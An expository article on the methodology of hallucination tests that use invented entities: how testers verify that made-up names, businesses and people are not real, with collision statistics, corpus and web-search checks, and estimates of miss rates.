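# Checking that invented test entities do not really exist

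## What a test with invented entities assumes

Large language models sometimes confidently give details that have no basis in their training text or in anything the user supplied. Researchers call this hallucination or fabrication. An invented-entity test measures one form of it. Testers make up a person, paper, company, law or species, ask a model about it, and count the replies that treat it as real.

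A test with invented entities needs no answer key, because any description of something that does not exist is wrong. The scorer only has to check whether the model gave one. This assumes that the entity really does not exist. A tester who makes up a plausible bookshop may have named a real one, and a model that describes it correctly is then counted as having fabricated. An item labelled as invented but in fact real is a collision. How much collisions matter depends on what the tester means by "does not exist", which varies between testers.

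### From a made-up name to a fabrication rate

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ran *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, on thirteen language models. One of their example names is Storyhouse, for a bookstore in Hong Kong. To get such names, they told language models that they were opening a business in a given city and wanted a creative name that sounded familiar but did not already exist there. Two models proposed names and a third combined them, because when a single model made the names, the results depended on which model it was. The researchers then checked whether each candidate existed by searching the web, and put the names that passed into question templates, such as "I'm looking for information on" followed by the type of business, the place and the name.

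The model under test gives a substantive answer if it provides details about the item as if it were real. In the paper's sample of a bad reply, for example, the model describes Storyhouse as a bookstore with a unique collection of novels. The model abstains if it declines to describe the shop, calls it unknown or questions its existence. Another language model judges whether each reply shows a belief that the thing exists. On a sample of 440 replies, its verdicts matched human ones 94.77% of the time.

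The score is a simple proportion. For *N* questions about invented items, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if reply *i* is a substantive answer and 0 if it is an abstention. The fabrication rate is

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

Researchers use different names for this quantity. Bang and colleagues call it the false acceptance rate (at one point they word the ratio the other way round, but their results follow the definition above). Jung and Gonen (2026) call it the hallucination rate in *PHANTOMBENCH*, a collection of 62,411 invented terms and names. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) report the abstention rate, which is 1 − *F*, in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. On the invented businesses, events and brands in *HalluLens*, *F* ranged from 2.28% for Llama-3.1-405B to 77.98% for Mistral-7B. For GPT-4o it was 18.74%, or about 365 of 1,950 names.

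How often a model accepts an invented entity as real depends on both the model and the question. When Jung and Gonen asked six widely used open models whether a thing existed, the average rate was 16.2%. When they asked what it meant, which presupposes that it exists, the rate was 33.4%. The gap can be much wider for a single model. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 6.32% to 41.60% on a subset of invented technical terms.

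### Why the scoring is cheap

Questions about real things take far more work to mark. *HalluLens* also includes a test of long answers on Wikipedia topics, where the scorer has to break each answer into separate claims, find relevant passages and check every claim against them. The final verdicts agreed with human ones only 76.8% of the time. With an invented item, there is nothing to look up. Bang and colleagues write that, since no knowledge about it exists, "any information provided is considered a hallucination". Jung and Gonen also call giving any information about such an item "hallucination by definition".

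Both statements assume that nothing true can be said about the item. If the invented item happens to match something real, that assumption is false, and a tester can no longer conclude that the model made up the details it gave.

The two categories are coarse even when an item is truly invented, because some replies decline to describe the item but then make claims about related things. The instructions to the *HalluLens* judge include a reply that finds no information on the animal *Pseudopagurodes crinita* but describes the genus *Pseudopagurodes* as a group of hermit crabs. The sample verdict is that this reply shows no belief in the species. That seems right, but such side remarks can be false. Jung and Gonen inspected 64 abstentions by hand and found false or invented claims in 11 of them. For instance, when asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B replied that no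 such event appeared to be well documented, then described a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. *F* counts only acceptance of the invented item, so it misses anything else the model makes up.

### Three meanings of "does not exist"

To call an answer a hallucination, testers need something to compare it with. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) defines a "reference world model", a formal statement of what is true in the given context, and counts an output as hallucinated if at least one of its claims is false by that reference. Testers who invent names can use the world itself, a large collection of text, or the model's training text as the reference.

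Under the **world standard**, nothing in the world bears the name in the sense the question gives it. (A Storyhouse in another city would not count if the question is about Hong Kong.) This is the standard ordinary users care about, since someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine wants to know whether the medicine exists, not whether it appears in a training set. It is also the only one of the three standards under which the scoring premise holds as stated, and a list of names that meets it will work for every model. But nobody can prove that a name meets it, because a tester can only search for the thing and fail to find it.

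The corpus standard requires that a name be unattested, meaning that it never occurs in a given text collection, or corpus. Jung and Gonen adopt this definition explicitly, using Dolma, a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. They argue that specialised terms and named things tend to leave a written trace somewhere, so a name's absence from the corpus is a reasonable proxy for nonexistence. *MemoReason* (2026), which replaces the real names in documents with fictitious ones, uses a similar criterion in its instructions to the model that generates them, which say that good names should feel "pronounceable but unattested". The standard gives a definite result that anyone with the same corpus can reproduce, but the result only shows whether the name occurs in that corpus. Real things can be missing from it, as Jung and Gonen acknowledge, and anything that got its name after the collection closed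 will be. A name can also occur in a novel, a typing error or a chance run of words without belonging to anything real.

The **training standard** requires that the name never occurred in the model's own training text. This fits the definition of hallucination in *HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, which separates hallucination from factual error. A model hallucinates when its output is inconsistent with its training text or with what the user supplied, whether or not the output is true. In the paper's example, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Games, and it names Tokyo. The answer is out of date, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training text. By the same reasoning, a true statement can be a hallucination if the model had no grounds for it.

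The argument for the training standard is that it isolates the behaviour under study, which is how a model responds when it has nothing to draw on. But few developers publish their training text, so outsiders usually cannot check whether a name appears in it. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) wanted names that were unlikely to be in the training text, which they could not access. They passed made-up names through several filters meant to minimise overlap with real things, and they acknowledge that nobody can directly observe a model's familiarity with a name.

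Some models are exceptions because their training text is public. In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested the Pythia models, which were trained only on a collection called The Pile, so they could count how often names occurred in the training text. Across their eight question types, the median count ranged from 112 to 1,989 for real names and from 0 to 2 for invented names. Some invented names had therefore appeared in the training text, mostly in questions about people. For such models, a name that is absent from the corpus is also absent from the training text, provided the tester searches the right corpus. The same holds for OLMo-7B, which Jung and Gonen included because it was trained on Dolma.

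A tester without access to the training text can infer from a model's behaviour which entities are familiar to it. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) sorts real entities into known and unknown by how accurately a model answers questions about them, such as a player's birthplace and birth date. This method measures what the model can recall, which is not quite the same as what its training text contained.

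*HalluLens* combines two of the standards. It defines hallucination by the training text but, because training sets differ between models, uses items that are meant not to exist at all. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If nothing has a given name, no accurate document describes anything by that name, so no model can have learned facts about it, whatever text it was trained on. Nonexistence is a stronger condition than the definition needs, but it allows the same test to be used on many models.

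### The village shop

The standards give different results when a name belongs to something real but unrecorded. Suppose a tester makes up a name for a grocer's in a small village, and a grocer's there already has that name. The shop has no website, and no newspaper or directory has ever mentioned it. The item fails the world standard because the shop exists, but it passes the corpus and training standards.

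Suppose a model replies that the shop is family-run, opened in 1962 and sells its own jam. The model must have invented these details, because nothing in its training text concerned the shop. Even if the shop does sell its own jam, the model only guessed correctly, and it would have given much the same reply about a shop in another village. A scorer who marks the reply as a fabrication is therefore right, despite wrongly assuming that the shop does not exist.

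Some of what a model says about an invented entity may be reasonable inference. For example, it could safely say that a village grocer's probably sells bread. Srinivas and colleagues describe this as a retreat from the specific to the general, which a cooperative speaker makes when unsure. A scorer who counts "any information" would penalise it. A specific detail, such as a founding year, is better evidence of invention than a general remark. In practice, though, the Pythia models strongly preferred specific completions for unfamiliar names, even when a correct general one was available.

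If a single local-history page in the training text described the shop, the same reply might be accurate recall, and the scorer would be wrong to count it as a fabrication. A collision with a real entity distorts the fabrication rate only if the model had some chance to learn about that entity. The table sets out these two cases and three others.

| Item | Nothing bears the name | Absent from the tester's corpus | Absent from the training text | What a detailed answer shows |
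|---|---|---|---|---|
| New name that nobody has used | Yes | Yes | Yes | Invention |
| Village shop with no written trace | No | Yes | Yes | Invention, even if parts are true by luck |
| Village shop on one page that the model trained on and the corpus lacks | No | Yes | No | Possibly recall |
| Invented name from an older, published test | Yes | Possibly not | Possibly not | Invention, unless the reply identifies the test |
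| Sherlock Holmes | Yes | No | No | Usually, correct knowledge of fiction |

Bang and colleagues invent new names for each evaluation, because a published list can end up in the training text of later models.

### Which standard a purpose needs

A researcher who wants to know how a model behaves at the edge of its knowledge needs entities that are absent from the model's training data. An invented name that happens to match a real village shop does no harm if the shop isn't in that data. The cleanest studies use models whose training text is public, because researchers can search it. For other models, they have to infer that an entity was probably absent from training because it doesn't exist in the world or doesn't appear in a large corpus.

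Comparing commercial models relies on the same argument, but the argument must hold for every model. A name that appears in one developer's training text but not in another's would bias the comparison. The right standard here is that the entity does not exist anywhere in the world, and searches provide the evidence for this.

Invented names can also stand in for rare real ones, which are hard to collect and mark. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name. The rates for invented names correlated at 0.78 with those for rare real names (at most 15 occurrences in Dolma) and at 0.31 with those for common names. The corpus standard seems good enough for this purpose, because models will mostly treat an obscure real name that slips in like the invented names around it.

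When a claim is about the world, the invented entity must not exist. A tester who reports that a chatbot "described a company that does not exist" is wrong if the company exists, even if the chatbot had little information about it. Likewise, a test that rewards a model for telling users that a medicine is not real rewards a false statement if the medicine exists.

### Known fictional entities

Sherlock Holmes would be useless in an invented-entity test, even though he does not exist, because the test is meant to show what a model does with a name it has never encountered. A model can correctly say that Arthur Conan Doyle created Holmes and that he lives in Baker Street in the stories. A model that presents him as a historical detective is wrong, but its mistake is to confuse fiction with history, despite ample material in the training text to prevent it.

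Models also respond differently to familiar fiction, such as the city of Bikini Bottom, than to unfamiliar inventions, such as the city of Norminsk. Dies and colleagues showed 21 models 100 statements of one kind and then asked whether an ordinary true statement was correct. In tests about the locations of cities, models shown unfamiliar inventions typically stopped accepting about half of the true statements they had previously accepted (medians of 51% and 53% for two sets). After familiar fiction, the median was 27%.

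Asking a model whether an entity is real does not distinguish well-known fictional entities from made-up ones. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a model completes a question about an entity with "real" rather than "fictional". For an unmodified Qwen3-14B, well-known fictional entities scored on average 84.8 percentage points below real ones, and made-up entities 87.4 points below. Because both groups score as unreal, the tester has to separate them when choosing the items.

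The term "fictional entity" can mean either a character in published fiction or something invented for a test. Itai and colleagues use it in the second sense when they replace *Pride and Prejudice* in a question about authorship with *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel that lies beyond the model's knowledge. A made-up name can also match that of a minor character in a published novel. The name then meets the standard of not belonging to a real person, but a model that correctly places the character in the book has not fabricated anything.

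## How often invented names turn out to be real

Many invented names are already in use. The best figures come from Jung and Gonen, who made 109,573 candidates for *PHANTOMBENCH* by recombining parts of real terms and names. They searched for each one in Dolma, found 31,001 of them (28.3%), and drew the test items from the rest.

Of the rejected candidates, 82.9% occurred at least three times in the corpus, and 17.9% occurred more than 1,000 times. Only 11.0% occurred once.

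| Occurrences in Dolma | Rejected candidates | Share of rejected | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 | 5,549 | 17.9% | 5.1% |
| 101–1,000 | 6,578 | 21.2% | 6.0% |
| 51–100 | 2,373 | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| 11–50 | 5,754 | 18.6% | 5.3% |
| 6–10 | 2,463 | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| 3–5 | 2,987 | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 1,895 | 6.1% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 3,402 | 11.0% | 3.1% |

The search counted matching strings, which don't always name something real. It also covered lower-case spellings, so an invented "Conference on Water" would match a sentence about "a conference on water rights". Even a high count doesn't show that a name is real, since an ordinary phrase can occur thousands of times. Although 28.3% of candidates were attested, the share that named something real was probably lower.

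The corpus check also errs in the other direction, passing some real names as invented because many real things are missing from Dolma. Jung and Gonen gave Gemini 2.5 Flash access to Google Search and asked it about 2,260 items that had passed the check. It flagged 104 (4.6%) as existing.

### Why made-up names land on real ones

Recombining parts of real terms often produces another real term, because the terms of a field share a fairly small vocabulary and specialists have already used many of the combinations that make sense. To make a new term, Jung and Gonen took an existing term of up to four words and replaced half of its words. The replacements came from a pool of words from other real terms and blends, such as "entermolecule" from "enteric" and "macromolecule". Replacing "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with that blend gives "entermolecule chemistry", which probably nobody has used.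 But if the pool also contains "organic" or "physical", replacing "nuclear" with either word gives the name of a real branch of chemistry.

Invented named entities can also turn out to be real. Jung and Gonen made theirs by joining a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a rarer, more specific part. "Geneva International Music Competition", for example, splits into a city and a pattern that fits any city. Some other cities do hold music competitions, so replacing "Geneva" could produce a real name. More random combinations would match real names less often, but they would also sound less like names.

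A language model asked to invent a name has no list of unused ones to choose from. It produces one that sounds right, possibly because the name was in its training data. Testers therefore check the results, as Bang and colleagues did with web searches. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, told Llama 3.1 405B to make up plausible places that do not exist, then removed the real ones by comparing the results with map data.

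Language models can draw on a narrow range of names when they write fiction. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models, using prompts as plain as "Write a story". The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of the stories, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. Elias was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels, so the models were not simply copying the habits of human authors. One of the four, OLMo 3, has public training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source. Of the 78,958 stories in its later training stages, only 3,053 contained any of the eleven words most typical of the generated stories (the three names, plus words such as "lighthouse" and "clockmaker"). A small part of the training text seems to have had a large effect on the names and other details the model invents.

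Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found a similar concentration across 20 models and four languages. Under ordinary prompting, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average. Giving the models a list of forbidden names did not solve this, because they repeated other names instead, and the list more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registers.

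Both studies concern first names in stories, so neither measures how often names invented for tests match existing ones. They suggest that a tester who asks a model for a name will often get one it has also given to other users. An invented scientist called Elara may therefore share her full name with a character in a machine-written novel, even if no real person has it.

Short descriptive names are a problem however the tester comes up with them, because many owners reuse them. The wrong answers in the test by Wang and colleagues include a "Silver Spoon Cafe" in Beijing, a name a café anywhere might have. Storyhouse, the invented Hong Kong bookstore in *HalluLens*, shares its name with an arts centre in Chester, England. Britain, Ireland and Kenya each have a law called the Data Protection Act. Conference names often combine a common word for the event with the name of a field, which leaves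 few new names to invent.

A rough calculation shows how quickly such names run out. Suppose that café owners choose from 200 first words and 100 second words, which makes 20,000 possible names. If 50,000 cafés in a country each pick one at random, the chance that a particular name stays unused is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)^{50{,}000} \approx 0.08$$

In a single city with 1,000 cafés, the chance that no café has the invented name is about 95%. Adding a third word with 100 options would raise the chance for the whole country to about 98%. Owners and testers both prefer attractive names rather than picking at random, so a match is more likely than these figures suggest. A longer name or a narrower location still makes a match much less likely.

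### How many people share a name

Personal names are also short combinations of reused parts, and census data make it possible to estimate how often a combination occurs. Let *P* be the population, *f* the share of people with the first name and *s* the share with the surname. If first names and surnames are independent, the expected number of people with the full name is

$$E = P \times f \times s$$

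In a population of 340 million, roughly that of the United States, a first name shared by 0.1% of people has 340,000 bearers. If 0.01% of people have the surname, the expected number of people with both names is 34. The chance that nobody has a full name with E expected bearers is approximately *e*⁻ᴱ, which is practically zero when E is 34.

Real frequencies for both first and last names became available in April 2026, when the Census Bureau released first names for the first time since 1990. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), the files contain no combinations of first and last names, so the number of people with a given full name has to be estimated. The simplest way is to multiply the shares of the first and last names.

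Michael Smith is a suitable common name. How Many of Me's *How Common Is the Last Name Smith?*, which draws on the census table, reports 2,369,644 people named Smith in 2020, or 792.79 per 100,000. Those figures imply a base of about 299 million people. Sherwood News' *The most popular male and female names in the US* puts the number of Michaels, including close variants, at roughly 3.5 million, or about 1.2% of that base. For today's population, the formula gives about 32,000 Michael Smiths.

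Published name lists limit estimates for rare names because they omit any name with fewer than 100 bearers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* covers 53,615 first names and 156,621 surnames. Family History Daily's *Rarest Last Names in US* lists Umbenhower among the rarest of these surnames. If it has about 100 bearers, its share is 0.000033%, and the formula gives 1.3 people called Michael Umbenhower, so a very rare surname is not enough to rule out a real match when the first name is common.

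| Full name | Share with first name | Share with surname | Expected bearers in the US | Chance that nobody has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example with round numbers | 0.1% | 0.01% | 34 | Practically zero |
| Michael Smith | 1.2% | 0.79% | About 32,000 | Practically zero |
| Michael Umbenhower | 1.2% | 0.000033% | 1.3 | About 26% |
| Two names with 100 bearers each | 0.000033% | 0.000033% | 0.00004 | Over 99.99% |

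For a 95% chance that no living American has the name, the expected number of bearers must be about 0.05. If the first name and surname are equally rare, each can have at most about 3,600 bearers in the census. Many names that rare will look unusual to an American reader. The calculation also leaves out the dead and people in other countries, who matter if the question is about a historical figure or does not specify a country.

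The independence assumption is also wrong, sometimes badly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026) reports that surnames cluster by racial and Hispanic origin group. For example, 91% of people called Garcia identified as Hispanic. First names also vary between communities and generations. A first name and surname from the same community will therefore have more bearers than the formula predicts, and a pair from different communities will have fewer. The estimate is especially unreliable for rare surnames, because the bearers may belong to a few families that reuse first names.

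*The Most Common Name in the World is Not Charles Lin* (2025), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, jokes that if Mohammad is the most common first name in the world and Wang the most common surname, the most common full name must be Mohammad Wang. Multiplying the two names' shares would predict a great many people with that name, but this is a mistake because the two names are common in largely different populations. A tester would also be wrong to conclude that nobody uses the name. One reader replied to the post with a link to a book listed under the name Mohammad Wang.

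### A standard that testers can meet

It is usually impossible to establish that nobody has a given personal name. Someone almost certainly has an ordinary name, and there is no list of the full names of everyone, living and dead, to prove that a rare one is unused. A workable substitute is to establish that **no publicly documented person with that name fits the question**.

The condition is much easier to meet if it covers only people with the name who also fit the question. Suppose a question concerns a judge in a particular state, and one person in 1,000 fits that description (a high estimate for judges). Of the 34 expected bearers in the first example, 0.034 would be expected to fit, so the chance that none does is about 97%. For Michael Smith, about 32 people would still fit, so a very common name needs an extremely narrow description to meet the condition.

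The other restriction, counting only documented bearers of a name, makes the condition checkable. It weakens the test little, since a judge whom no text mentions does no more harm than the unrecorded village shop.

The description has to distinguish between people who share a name, though. The blog post's author supervised master's theses by two people named Charles Lin, one in 2001 on private information retrieval and the other in 2025 on Ramsey theory. A question about Charles Lin's master's thesis would fit both, even if it named the supervisor. Adding the year or the subject would tell them apart.

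### Avoiding real names altogether

Testers can also avoid ordinary names from the start. *MemoReason* does this, although it tests reasoning about supplied documents rather than fabrication. The model that makes its names is told not to use ordinary first names, surnames or place names, or anything that turns up on Wikipedia or in a web search. It also may not combine a common human name with an invented one, which is a sensible rule given the case of Michael Umbenhower.

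The rejected examples include Lucien, Margaux, Henrik, Stembridge and Redwick. The instructions also warn against slight edits of real names, and against endings such as "-ton", "-bridge" and "-bury" when the result looks like a real town or family name. The remaining names should resemble "plausible names while still looking clearly invented".

Those two aims conflict. The resulting documents include a country called Velanthor, a Telvoran Conflict and a politician named Tarvien Molquesp. The instructions also forbid fantasy-style spellings, yet these names would fit in a fantasy novel. An odd surname may also belong to a real person. Family History Daily puts the number of distinct American surnames in 2020 at nearly 6.4 million, and the published census list covers only about 2.4% of them.

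The odd names matter less in *MemoReason*, because the model is given a document and only needs to reason about its contents. In an invented-entity test, they could reveal that the entity is invented. A model asked about Tarvien Molquesp may abstain because the name looks made up, so its abstention is weak evidence of how it would treat an unfamiliar but ordinary name.

Jung and Gonen found that models fabricated more often about invented items that looked more plausible, such as those closer to the real term or name they came from. The rank correlations were only about 0.2, but they had the same sign in all seven models. Using stranger names would therefore tend to lower the measured fabrication rate without making the model more reliable on the names users type. For questions about people, an ordinary-sounding but uncommon name with a narrow description seems better, as long as the tester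 checks that no real person fits it.

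## Searching the web and large text collections

An invented name is unusable if a tester finds a real thing with that name, but even when the tester finds none, one may exist somewhere the search did not reach. Testers have used ordinary search engines, fixed text collections and language models, and each method misses different things.

### Looking a name up in a search engine

Bang and colleagues checked the businesses, events and product brands in *HalluLens* with the Brave Search API, which lets a program query the Brave search engine. Checking the 1,950 names in the finished lists by hand would have taken 65 hours at two minutes a name, not counting the candidates that failed.

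According to the paper, a name fails if it is found in the search results, which could mean several things. A program could reject a name whenever the search returns any page, but this would reject almost every name, because search engines usually return loosely related pages when nothing matches. It could instead look for the exact name in the titles and extracts of the results, which would also reject names that occur only in a novel or belong to something in another country. Or a person or a language model could read the results and decide whether any describes a thing of the right kind in the right place.

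The Storyhouse example suggests that the check was fairly narrow. A search for "Storyhouse" alone should find the arts centre in Chester, and a program that rejected every name it found would then have dropped the name. Perhaps the query also contained "bookstore" and "Hong Kong", or perhaps the results didn't include the centre. Adding the type and place makes sense because the question is about a bookstore in Hong Kong, but the search can then miss a real shop whose only web page gives a street address and never uses the word "bookstore". Searching both with and without the description reduces that risk but produces more results to judge.

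A search engine can return only the pages in its index, and the relevant page may rank below the results the program reads. Small local businesses are especially easy to miss. Many have no website and appear only in a map listing or on a social media page that the search engine cannot read. Bang and colleagues spread their invented businesses over cities that books mention rarely, moderately often or frequently. A web search probably misses a larger share of real cafés in the rarely mentioned cities.

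Brave reports that answers generated using its search service reached an F1-score of 94.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted answers that are correct. The service is evidently good at finding documented facts, but every SimpleQA question has a known answer, so the score is weak evidence of how often the service would find a café that almost nobody has written about.

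### Searching a fixed collection for an exact match

Jung and Gonen searched version 1.7 of Dolma instead. It contains more than 2.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 15 sources, including web pages, academic papers, books, computer code and encyclopaedias. Reading all of it for every candidate would be impractical, so they used Infini-gram, a search tool with a prebuilt index. The index lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find a phrase, the program compares it with the middle entry in the list, then repeats this in the half where the phrase would appear. Searching a single list of 2.6 trillion positions takes about 42 steps.

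The search distinguishes capital from small letters, so Jung and Gonen ran it with four spellings of each candidate. For the invented "Battle for Wagner", these are:

- the name as generated, "Battle for Wagner"
- a capital on every word, "Battle For Wagner"
- a capital on the first letter only, "Battle for wagner"
- no capitals, "battle for wagner"

A candidate name passed only if its matches across the whole collection totaled zero, so nobody had to judge the results.

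This means that anyone who runs the same four searches on the same version of Dolma should get the same counts, and that no ranking can hide a match. But because the rule matches text literally, it misses a name that the collection contains only in full capitals, as on some medicine packaging, or with a comma or hyphen that the candidate lacks. It also counts ordinary phrases as matches, which is one reason it rejected as many as 28.3% of the candidates.

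Jung and Gonen still had enough candidates after those losses, with 78,572 left, but the losses were probably not random. A natural-sounding combination of common words is more likely to occur somewhere in 3.4 billion documents than an awkward one such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital". Models fabricate somewhat more often about plausible names, so a strict filter may make the test slightly too easy.

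Dolma also has gaps, since it is mostly in English and its text ends in 2023. One item that passed the check is the "Polish Amarante municipal election". Amarante is a real town in Portugal that holds municipal elections, but local newspapers write about them in Portuguese, so even a correct English name for one of those elections might have no match in Dolma.

### Asking a model that can search the web

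Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search as a second check on names that had passed the Dolma search. A model used this way writes its own queries and gives a verdict based on the results. Unlike a literal search, it can distinguish a name from an ordinary phrase and find entities that web pages describe in other words.

The model flagged 104 of the 2,260 names (4.6%) and gave no usable answer for another 150, because 34 requests ended in an error and 116 replies were empty. It flagged 4.9% of the 2,110 names for which it gave an answer. Jung and Gonen excluded both the flagged and the unanswered names when they recalculated their results. A failed request is not evidence that a name is unused, so an automated check that treats an error as "no match found" would let unchecked names into the test.

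The count does not show how many of the 104 names belong to real things, because the model may have written a poor query, mistaken a similar name for the same one or ignored the results. When Jung and Gonen asked the same model without web access whether the items existed, it accepted 3.30% of the 1,060 terms and 10.42% of the 1,200 named entities, about 160 items in all. With Google Search it accepted only 104, even though a search should turn up additional real things, so some of the earlier acceptances were probably mistakes that the search results corrected. The comparison is rough because the questions may have been worded differently, but a model that readily accepts invented names could also accept weak search results as proof.

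### Asking a model from memory

The easiest check is to ask a language model, without searching. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, studied how to trace a model's answer back to the document it learned from. They needed documents on topics no model had read about, so they had three language models write encyclopaedia-style articles on fictional topics. They then showed a language model the title of each article and asked whether it was a real concept, person, event or entity documented in books, news, Wikipedia or similar sources. The model had to answer "Yes" or "No". After they applied this filter and removed near-duplicates, 3,537 articles remained.

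Asking a model whether a name is real will catch famous names that a generating model has reused by accident. But a model can recognise only what it learned in training and can recall. If its training data did not mention a village festival, it cannot distinguish the festival's name from an invented one, and the correct answer for both would be "I don't know". The prompt used by Li and colleagues does not allow that answer, so a cautious model will answer "No" for both names, and the real festival will be wrongly accepted as fictional.

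Jung and Gonen's results suggest this is a common problem. Models abstained at similar rates, and in similar ways, on invented names and rare real ones. The researchers sorted abstentions into five kinds, such as expressing uncertainty, suggesting a similar name or asking for more context. They then measured how much the mix of kinds differed between groups of names, on a scale from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the distance was 0.17 between invented and rare real names, and 0.55 between invented and common real names. A tester reading the model's replies would therefore struggle to tell an obscure real thing from an invented one.

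Models also make the opposite mistake and judge invented entities to be real. When Jung and Gonen asked six models whether items in the full benchmark existed, the average share accepted as real ranged from 4.84% for Qwen 3 8B to 46.46% for Gemma 3 12B. Filtering with Gemma would discard nearly half of the good candidates.

As with the village shop, missing a real name does little harm if the tested model has no information about the entity. But a model larger or newer than the one used for checking might have information about the village festival, and its correct description would then count as a fabrication.

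### Results that change or mislead

Search works badly where few people publish online. *HalluSearch at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Abdallah and El-Beltagy, 2025) describes a system that searches the web for evidence to find false statements in the output of language models. The system ranked fourth in the competition in both English and Czech, but had difficulty with languages that have little online coverage. It checked statements rather than names, but a check for existence has the same weakness, because even a better query will not find a real shop that has no page about it online.

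Sometimes a search finds a page that merely repeats something a machine made up. For instance, if a website publishes a model's invented list of cafés, the next tester who searches for one of them will find a page that seems to confirm it exists. Research papers have the same effect. Jung and Gonen print "Methods in Intelligent Human" as an example of an invented name, so an exact search may now lead to their paper. The articles made by Li and colleagues would be even more misleading if someone copied them to an ordinary website, because they are written to look like encyclopaedia entries.

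To find out whether such a thing exists, a tester can look for evidence that does not depend on the suspect page, such as a street address or a dated news report. But it is better to leave the name out of the test either way, because later models may have trained on the page.

Search results can also vary with the date, the user's location and the version of the service, and the search company may change its ranking without notice. In the instructions for the *HalluLens* code, Bang and colleagues ask users to supply an access key for Brave but also allow them to use a different search service, so two teams may run the same test with different filters. Services can also disappear. Microsoft retired its Bing Search APIs in August 2025, and nobody can now rerun a check that relied on them. If testers save the query, the date, the settings and the raw results, others can at least see what they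 saw.

Dolma does not change, so it avoids these problems but becomes less complete each year. A reasonable compromise is to search a fixed collection, so that others can reproduce the result, and to search the web shortly before the test to find more recent entities.

### What an empty result proves

An empty search result makes it less likely that a name is real. The probability that remains depends on how often the search misses real things and how likely the name was to be real before the search.

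Let *p* be the share of candidates that name something real before the check, and *m* the miss rate, the share of those real names that the check fails to find. Of *N* candidates, *pN* are real, and *pmN* of these pass. If the check never wrongly flags an invented name, all (1 − *p*)*N* invented names pass too. The share of passing names that are still real is therefore

$$c = \frac{pm}{pm + 1 - p}$$

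If the tester puts all the passing names into the test, this is the collision share.

| Share real before the search (*p*) | Still real if *m* = 5% | Still real if *m* = 10% | Still real if *m* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 2.1% | 4.1% | 11.4% |
| 60% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 31.0% |
| 90% | 31.0% | 47.4% | 73.0% |

How likely an invented name is to be in use after a search finds nothing depends heavily on how likely it was before the search. In the earlier café example, the chance that a given two-word name was in use was about 92% for the whole country but only 5% for a single city. If a search that finds nine out of ten real cafés returns nothing for the invented name, the chance that the name is in use is still about 53% for the country but only 0.5% for the city. A tester can therefore gain more by adding a city to the question than by improving the search.

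Jung and Gonen's two checks can serve as a worked example. Assume for the moment that both were always right when they flagged a name, and that together they found every real one. Out of 1,000 candidates, the Dolma search would reject 283 and pass 717. Gemini with Google Search would then flag 4.6% of the 717, or about 33. That makes 316 real names, of which Dolma missed 33:

$$m = \frac{33}{283 + 33} \approx 0.10$$

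On these assumptions, the Dolma search missed about a tenth of the real names. Putting *p* = 0.316 and *m* = 0.104 into the formula gives back the 4.6%.

This figure is only illustrative, because any of its assumptions could be wrong. Many strings that occur in Dolma are ordinary phrases, and if only half of the 283 rejected candidates named something real, the miss rate would be about 19%. If instead half of Gemini's 33 flags were mistakes, it would be about 5.5%. Gemini must also have missed some real things, which would raise the estimate. The 2,260 names were also not a random sample of those that passed. Technical terms made up 47% of them but 59% of the full benchmark, and technical terms may turn out to be real more or less often than the other names.

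The tester could also run the second check on a random sample of the rejected candidates. The share for which Gemini found nothing real would give a rough estimate of how many Dolma matches were chance runs of words.

The formula also assumes that the check flags no invented names. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of them, the number of invented names that pass falls, and the collision share becomes

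$$c = \frac{pm}{pm + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With *p* = 30% and *m* = 10%, a false-alarm rate of 20% raises the collision share from 4.1% to 5.1%, because the same number of real names remains in a smaller test.

### Why a second search may add little

If two checks miss real names independently, their miss rates multiply. Two searches that each miss 10% of real names would together miss 1%. In practice, searches tend to miss the same names, so the combined miss rate tends to be higher than that.

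Suppose 80 of 1,000 real businesses have left no trace online, and each of two search engines misses those 80 plus another 20 chosen at random from the remaining 920. Each engine then misses 10% of the businesses. Both miss the 80 without a trace and, on average, less than one of the others, so their combined miss rate is about 8%, eight times the 1% obtained by multiplying their individual rates. If 30% of the candidates were real, the second search would lower the collision share only from 4.1% to 3.3%, not to the 0.4% expected from a 1% miss rate.

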